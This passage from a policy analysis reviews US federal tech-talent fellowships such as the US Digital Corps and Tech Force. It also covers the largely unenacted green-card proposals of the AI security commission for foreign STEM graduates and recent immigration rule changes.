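The fellowship took 40 people in 2022, 48 in 2023 and 70 in 2024. GSA chose the 2024 class from more than 2,000 applicants (GSA, 2024), so the class could probably have been much larger. There was no 2025 class because of a federal hiring freeze. The 2024 recruits finished in the summer of 2026. Kuang (2026) reported in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* that there were 71 graduates and that 87 percent were continuing in full-time roles. Their projects included updating a government website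 and helping to speed up the Agriculture Department's environmental reviews, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026).

That is a good result for a government that, according to the commission, drives technologists away. But it covers only about 62 people, all of whom wanted a government job enough to get through a very competitive selection, and it is too early to know how long they will stay. It is unclear whether GSA will recruit another class, because the Trump administration now has a much larger programme for similar applicants.

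The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) started that programme, the US Tech Force, in December 2025. It also offers two-year jobs to early-career technologists, so it is closer to the US Digital Corps than to anything NSCAI proposed. OPM wanted 1,000 people in the first group. In November 2026 its director, Scott Kupor, said "just about 500 engineers" were working at agencies, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers, roughly half of initial goal* (2026).

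Tech Force's main difficulty, at least at first, was getting recruits started rather than finding them. By May OPM had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work, and in June about 60 had. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval scheme for cloud software, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference, the rule that favours former service members in federal hiring, had made it hard to bring in Tech Force candidates. His superiors temporarily placed him on leave after the post. An OPM spokesperson insisted that the programme would reach its goal.

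Even at half its target, Tech Force supplies far more labour than the reserve was likely to. Matching 500 full-time engineers would take about 3,400 reservists working 38 days each. But Tech Force's two-year posts are meant for beginners, so they are unlikely to attract the kind of person the commission hoped to recruit part-time, someone with 15 years' experience and a senior job in industry.

OPM has also begun recruiting for particular agencies. It launched NASA Force in March 2026, and a Pentagon version began in June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Kupor plans more such programs.

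The first Tech Force engineers will finish in 2028, and what happens to them then is undecided. A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026). Its sponsor introduced it only weeks before the end of the 119th Congress, so it will probably have to be reintroduced in 2027.

A permanent job is more appealing if it offers a chance to advance, which the career fields NSCAI wanted were meant to provide. They included new civilian job categories, including software engineering, knowledge management, data science and AI, as well as military tracks in which specialists could advance without becoming managers. It is unclear how far agencies have put these into practice. Where they have not, a Tech Force engineer who stays on could face the same rotation out of technical work as Schmidt's cyber analyst.

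## What happened to green cards for foreign STEM graduates?

Congress has not enacted any of the commission's green-card proposals. The House passed an exemption for STEM graduates in February 2022, but negotiators left it out of the final law, and later versions also failed to pass Congress. The Biden administration instead made some existing visas and green-card categories easier to use. Approval rates in two green-card categories that scientists often use have since fallen sharply, and the Trump administration wants to tighten the rules for employers who sponsor foreign workers.

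### The National Security Immigration Act

In *The Talent Competition*, the blueprint for chapter 10 of its final report, NSCAI asked Congress to pass a National Security Immigration Act. The act would give a green card to any foreign national who earned a STEM doctorate from an accredited American university, had a job offer in a STEM field and posed no national security risk. The FBI and the intelligence agencies would vet applicants. These graduates would be exempt from the annual limit on employment-based green cards and from the limit on the share that can go to people from any one country.

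The commission also wanted to double the annual limit on employment-based green cards, from 140,000 to 280,000. A new entrepreneur visa would let founders stay for a trial period while they built a company, and the money they had raised would count as evidence that they qualified. Another temporary visa would admit students, researchers and founders in emerging technologies, which the National Science Foundation would list every three years.

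NSCAI also listed steps that the executive branch could take under existing law, most of them through US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides immigration applications. One step concerned the O-1, a temporary visa with no annual limit for people of "extraordinary ability". Applicants had to meet three of eight criteria, which suited academics with publications and prizes better than engineers who had built successful products. NSCAI wanted clearer criteria, a lower threshold and more credit for work in industry.

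The commission also asked the President to promote the International Entrepreneur Rule, which lets some founders stay temporarily without a visa. It called for agencies to make it easier for visa holders to change jobs, and to look for ways to reissue green cards wasted through bureaucratic error. More than 326,000 had been wasted this way by 2009.

### How much difference would it have made?

The National Foundation for American Policy, an immigration research group, estimated that the doctoral measure would produce about 10,000 green cards a year, according to an article posted by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

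Most of those graduates would have stayed anyway. Jeremy Neufeld directs immigration policy at the Institute for Progress, a research organisation that wants more skilled immigration. His *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (2025) cites an estimate that 77 percent of foreign graduates with science and engineering doctorates remain in the country. If that is right, the exemption would have kept at most about 2,300 people a year who would otherwise have left. In a letter to senators, Schmidt and Work complained about "educating the world's best and brightest only to let them return home", but they also wrote that 70 to 90 percent of foreign STEM doctoral students wanted to stay.

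Past graduates may be a poor guide to how many will stay, though, because the queue for green cards is getting longer. Neufeld cites research finding that each extra year of waiting cuts the share of new PhDs who stay by more than five percentage points. A green card also affects what work people can do if they stay. Companies must enter a lottery for most H-1Bs, the main temporary work visa for graduates. Universities are exempt from the cap on these visas, so some researchers remain in academia to get one. Neufeld (2026) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld* that 7 percent of foreign-born PhDs work in research roles at startups, compared with 16 percent of those born in the United States.

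Doubling the overall limit would have affected many more people. Spouses and children count towards the 140,000 limit, and some cards go to investors and religious workers, so only about 60,000 a year go to people chosen for their skills or jobs. More than a million approved petitions are waiting. Even if nobody else joined the queue, clearing them would take about 17 years at that rate, or roughly eight if the limit were doubled.

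The wait depends heavily on nationality. According to the dates in Ma's *EB‑2 NIW Approval Rate in 2026*, the queue for people with advanced degrees had reached Indians who joined in November 2013, Chinese applicants who joined in October 2021 and most others who joined in April 2025. Indians who join now face a far longer wait. The Congressional Research Service projected in 2020 that an Indian entering that queue in 2030 would wait 436 years.

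None of the proposals would have brought many people into government quickly. With few exceptions, permanent civil service jobs and security clearances are open only to citizens, and permanent residents normally have to wait five years to apply for citizenship. If Congress had passed the exemption at the end of 2021, the first recipients could have applied for citizenship around the end of 2026, after the commission's 2025 deadline for being AI-ready. The long-term effect on defence work could still be large. Neufeld reports that 85 percent of high-skilled immigrants on projects funded by the Defense Department are naturalized citizens, and people waiting for green cards cannot start the five-year wait for citizenship.

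### Jobs, spies and degree mills

Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator from Missouri, argued in August 2026 that abuse of the H-1B visa and of green-card sponsorship lets companies "replace American workers with cheaper foreign labor", according to IANS's *US Senator Targets H-1B Green Card Pathway for Indians* (2026). The commission's draft was open to this objection because it required a job offer but set no minimum salary and did not require employers to look for an American first. Graduates might accept low pay in exchange for permanent residence, which could hold down wages in the fields the government most wants Americans to enter. NSCAI itself thought Americans needed more persuading to do doctorates, and proposed fellowships with stipends of $70,000 a year.

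The commission replied that foreign workers are easy to underpay because they depend on their employer for a green card, and that someone who already has one can quit. That is a good answer to the worry about exploitation, but a larger supply of workers can lower wages even when all of them are free to quit. Economists who have compared companies that won and lost the H-1B lottery disagree about whether the winners hired fewer other workers. The doctoral exemption would probably have little effect on the whole labour market, because so few of the recipients would otherwise have left the country, though the effect might be noticeable in a narrow specialism.

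Espionage is a harder problem. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wanted to stop Chinese nationals from studying STEM subjects in the United States. US officials have arrested participants in the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government scheme to recruit researchers from abroad. Vetting at graduation cannot show whether a foreign government will approach a graduate or threaten their relatives ten years later. A green card also removes a safeguard, because companies may need an export licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee, but not if that employee is a permanent resident.

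NSCAI called immigration restrictions "far too blunt a tool" for this problem. It predicted that companies would move research to wherever the researchers were, including China, where secrets would be harder to protect. Schmidt told a congressional hearing that Chinese researchers were the leading authors on the key AI papers and that losing them all would hurt America's lead. The commission also saw an advantage in taking talent from a rival, since China would have to either lose its researchers or stop them from going abroad.

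These arguments are strong against Cotton's ban but weaker as a defence of automatic green cards, since a government could welcome Chinese students and still want to wait several years before giving them permanent residence. However, most Chinese doctoral graduates already stay, so the United States runs much of the risk now.

Universities might also in effect sell residence. Neufeld warns that a green card for every diploma would encourage "degree mills", colleges whose students enrol mainly to immigrate, and notes that similar policies in the UK and Canada brought in less skilled immigrants. But he supports exempting STEM doctorates. A doctorate takes so long that few people would do one just for the green card. The commission's proposal covered only doctorates and excluded fully online degrees, but it would have accepted a doctorate from any accredited university, however little research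 the university did.

### Where the bills stopped

| Measure | Who would have qualified | Yearly limit on workers | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments to the NDAAs for fiscal years 2021 and 2022 | Scientists and experts essential to defence technology | 10, rising to 100 | Passed the House both times; negotiators dropped it |
| US Citizenship Act of 2021 | STEM doctoral graduates of US universities, among many other groups | None for these graduates | No vote in either chamber |
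| America COMPETES Act, section 80303 (2022) | STEM master's and doctoral graduates of research universities | None | Passed the House; absent from the CHIPS and Science Act |
| Defense Department request for the fiscal year 2023 NDAA | Graduates, workers and founders in fields important to national security | 200 | No vote in either chamber |
| Amendment to the House NDAA for fiscal year 2023 | STEM doctoral graduates in critical fields | None | House Rules Committee refused to allow a vote |
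| FORTRESS Act, for the fiscal year 2025 NDAA | Researchers from allied and partner countries in critical fields | 5,000 | Not enacted |
| Keep STEM Talent Act (2019 to 2025 versions) | STEM master's and doctoral graduates of US universities | None | Not enacted |

The US Citizenship Act, President Biden's main immigration bill, included the doctoral exemption. It would also have stopped counting spouses and children towards the annual limit, which could have more than doubled the number of workers who got green cards. But the bill also offered a path to citizenship to about 11 million unauthorized immigrants. Republicans opposed that, and the evenly divided Senate was never likely to pass the bill.

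Schmidt and Work tried to separate their proposal from that dispute. In 2021 they sent the Senate Judiciary Committee draft text that covered only people with STEM doctorates and included the job offer and vetting requirements, according to a news report posted by CSET. The Senate was then working on a bill to compete with China in technology, which it passed that June without the exemption.

The House put a broader exemption in its own competition bill, the America COMPETES Act. To qualify, graduates would need an approved green-card petition and a degree from a university that spent at least $25 million a year on research, which would exclude most degree mills. People with only a master's degree would also have to work in a critical industry. Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, opposed adding immigration measures to the bill. The exemption was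 gone by the time the CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022.

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had tried to attach a narrower version to the defence bill. The Ways and Means Committee rejected a filing fee to cover its cost, and the House Rules Committee then blocked the proposal because it would have added to the deficit. NSCAI had argued that more skilled immigrants would reduce the deficit, but that argument did not help under the budget rules.

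The same rules had already weakened an earlier proposal by James Langevin and Elise Stefanik. Their 2020 bill would have admitted 100 defence researchers in its first year and 500 a year by its fifth. When they turned the bill into an NDAA amendment, they cut the number to ten a year to avoid a cost. The House passed that amendment, and Langevin's version the following year, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure both times. Ten researchers a year could hardly threaten American jobs or the budget, so the problem was probably that the measure dealt with immigration at all.

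To reduce the risk of espionage, the FORTRESS Act would have limited its green cards to citizens of countries in NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance or the Quad, which includes India but not China. The green cards would have been conditional on further vetting and three years of research work. This restriction on nationality is easier to defend on security grounds, but it gives up the commission's aim of drawing researchers away from China. Neufeld was still recommending a similar programme to Congress in March 2026.

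The Keep STEM Talent Act, which Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois has introduced repeatedly, does more to protect American workers. NAFSA, an international education association that supports the bill, says the 2025 version requires a salary above the local median and proof that no qualified American is available for the job. Students already in the country would also need new vetting before starting a STEM master's or doctorate. The salary rule would exclude many new graduates, but it would also make it harder for degree mills to exploit the bill, which covers master's degrees from any American university. No version got a vote in the three Congresses before 2025, and the latest does not appear to have had one either.

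Some members of Congress now support the American White-Collar Worker Jobs Act, which would abolish the permits that let foreign students work after graduation (Chowdhury 2026, *American White-Collar Worker Jobs Act explained*). Neufeld told Congress that 64 percent of foreign STEM graduates enter the US workforce on one of these permits, so without them the country would probably lose far more graduates than the doctoral exemption would have kept.

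### What the Biden administration did without Congress

In May 2021 the Department of Homeland Security abandoned the first Trump administration's plan to abolish the International Entrepreneur Rule, but founders still had no dedicated visa.

USCIS made a bigger change in January 2022, when it explained for the first time how people with STEM doctorates could qualify for an O-1A, the type of O-1 that covers science and business. NSCAI had asked for clearer standards. USCIS kept the threshold of three criteria. Use of the O-1A in STEM fields rose by 33 percent over the next two years.

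The agency also issued guidance on national interest waivers, which let people with advanced degrees apply for a green card without a job offer or a test of whether an American could do the work. Applicants must show that their work has merit and national importance, that they are well placed to do it, and that the country would benefit from waiving the usual requirements. The commission's blueprint did not mention these waivers, and Ma traces the guidance to an executive order that Biden signed in February 2021, a month before the final report.

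USCIS approved 5,600 waivers for people in STEM fields in fiscal year 2019 and 21,240 in fiscal year 2023. But total STEM approvals in the advanced-degree category, with and without waivers, fell slightly over the same period, from 59,950 to 57,150. The guidance seems mostly to have moved people onto a route that did not tie them to an employer. Only Congress can raise the limits on green cards, so people with approved waivers still had to join the queue.

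Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 told Homeland Security to finish updating the H-1B rules and the State Department to reconsider which exchange visitors had to go home for two years after their stay. In December 2024, Homeland Security made it easier for research organisations to hire outside the H-1B limit, and the State Department freed many Indian and Chinese researchers from the two-year requirement. The order also told the Labor Department to ask whether AI and other STEM jobs belonged on Schedule A, a list of occupations for which employers can skip the test of the American labour market. The department collected comments until May 2024 but did not add any of these jobs to the list.

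### Tighter rules since 2025

Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, but that did not undo the rules that agencies had already finished. The waivers also survived, although USCIS now approves far fewer of them:

| Fiscal year | Waiver petitions received | Approved | Denied | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21,973 | 10,316 | 468 | 95.7% |
| 2023 | 39,803 | 31,889 | 8,172 | 79.6% |
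| 2024 | 63,549 | 27,526 | 11,256 | 71.0% |
| 2025 | 66,276 | 19,532 | 15,863 | 55.2% |
| 2026, first nine months | 40,363 | 9,238 | 9,585 | 49.1% |

Ma's figures, taken from USCIS data, cover all fields and show that the approval rate was already falling under Biden. The average application may have become weaker as filings tripled, but USCIS has not explained the decline. National Law Review attributes it to officers demanding evidence of measurable benefits to the country rather than future potential, which would be hard for a new graduate to provide. The rate fell to 35.7 percent in the summer of 2025, then recovered to 55.3 percent by the spring of 2026. By the end of June, more than 96,000 petitions were waiting for a decision.

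The EB-1A, the green card for extraordinary ability, has suddenly become harder to get. USCIS approved about 75 percent of petitions near the end of Biden's term but only 32 percent in the spring of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Visa category that paved Melania’s path to US citizenship sees ‘huge decline’* (2026). The approval rate for the temporary O-1 visa was still 91.2 percent in early 2026, according to Immi-USA's *USCIS Approval Rates Q2 2026 Insights For EB-2 NIW, O-1, & EB-1A*, although that figure also includes artists and entertainers. Talented researchers can therefore still get permission to work in the United States fairly easily, but they have a much poorer chance of settling there.

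The administration's $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers does not apply to people who switch from a student visa, so it mainly hurts employers who recruit from abroad. The H-1B lottery now favours more senior workers, which puts new graduates at a disadvantage. Law360's *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa Extension Petitions* reported that USCIS also wants to stop deferring to its earlier approvals when workers extend their visas. In August 2026 the agency began letting officers reject poorly documented applications without first asking for more evidence, according to Times of Oman's *US tightens immigration benefit processing rules* (2026).

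Law360's *Immigration Policy Marked By Uncertainty So Far In 2026* (2026) described a new requirement that green card applicants apply from abroad. In 2023 three-quarters of employment-based green cards went to people already in the country, so a strict version of this rule could force many scientists to leave their jobs while they applied. In August, Giaritelli's *All visa appointments canceled until further notice* (2026) reported that the State Department was suspending and rescheduling every immigrant visa appointment. While that lasted, applicants who had gone abroad would have been unable to finish the process.

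In November 2026 the Labor Department proposed abolishing Schedule A, the list that might have been extended to AI jobs under Biden's order. Prokerala's *US proposes tougher green-card hiring checks* (2026) reported that employers would also have to advertise a job for at least 90 days before sponsoring a foreign worker for it. Employers could not tailor the job to that worker, according to The New Indian Express' *US proposes stricter green card rules, longer hiring process for foreign workers* (2026). LawFuel's *Labor Department Proposes to Rebuild the PERM Labor Market Test* (2026) reported that the department is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and that the existing rules apply in the meantime.
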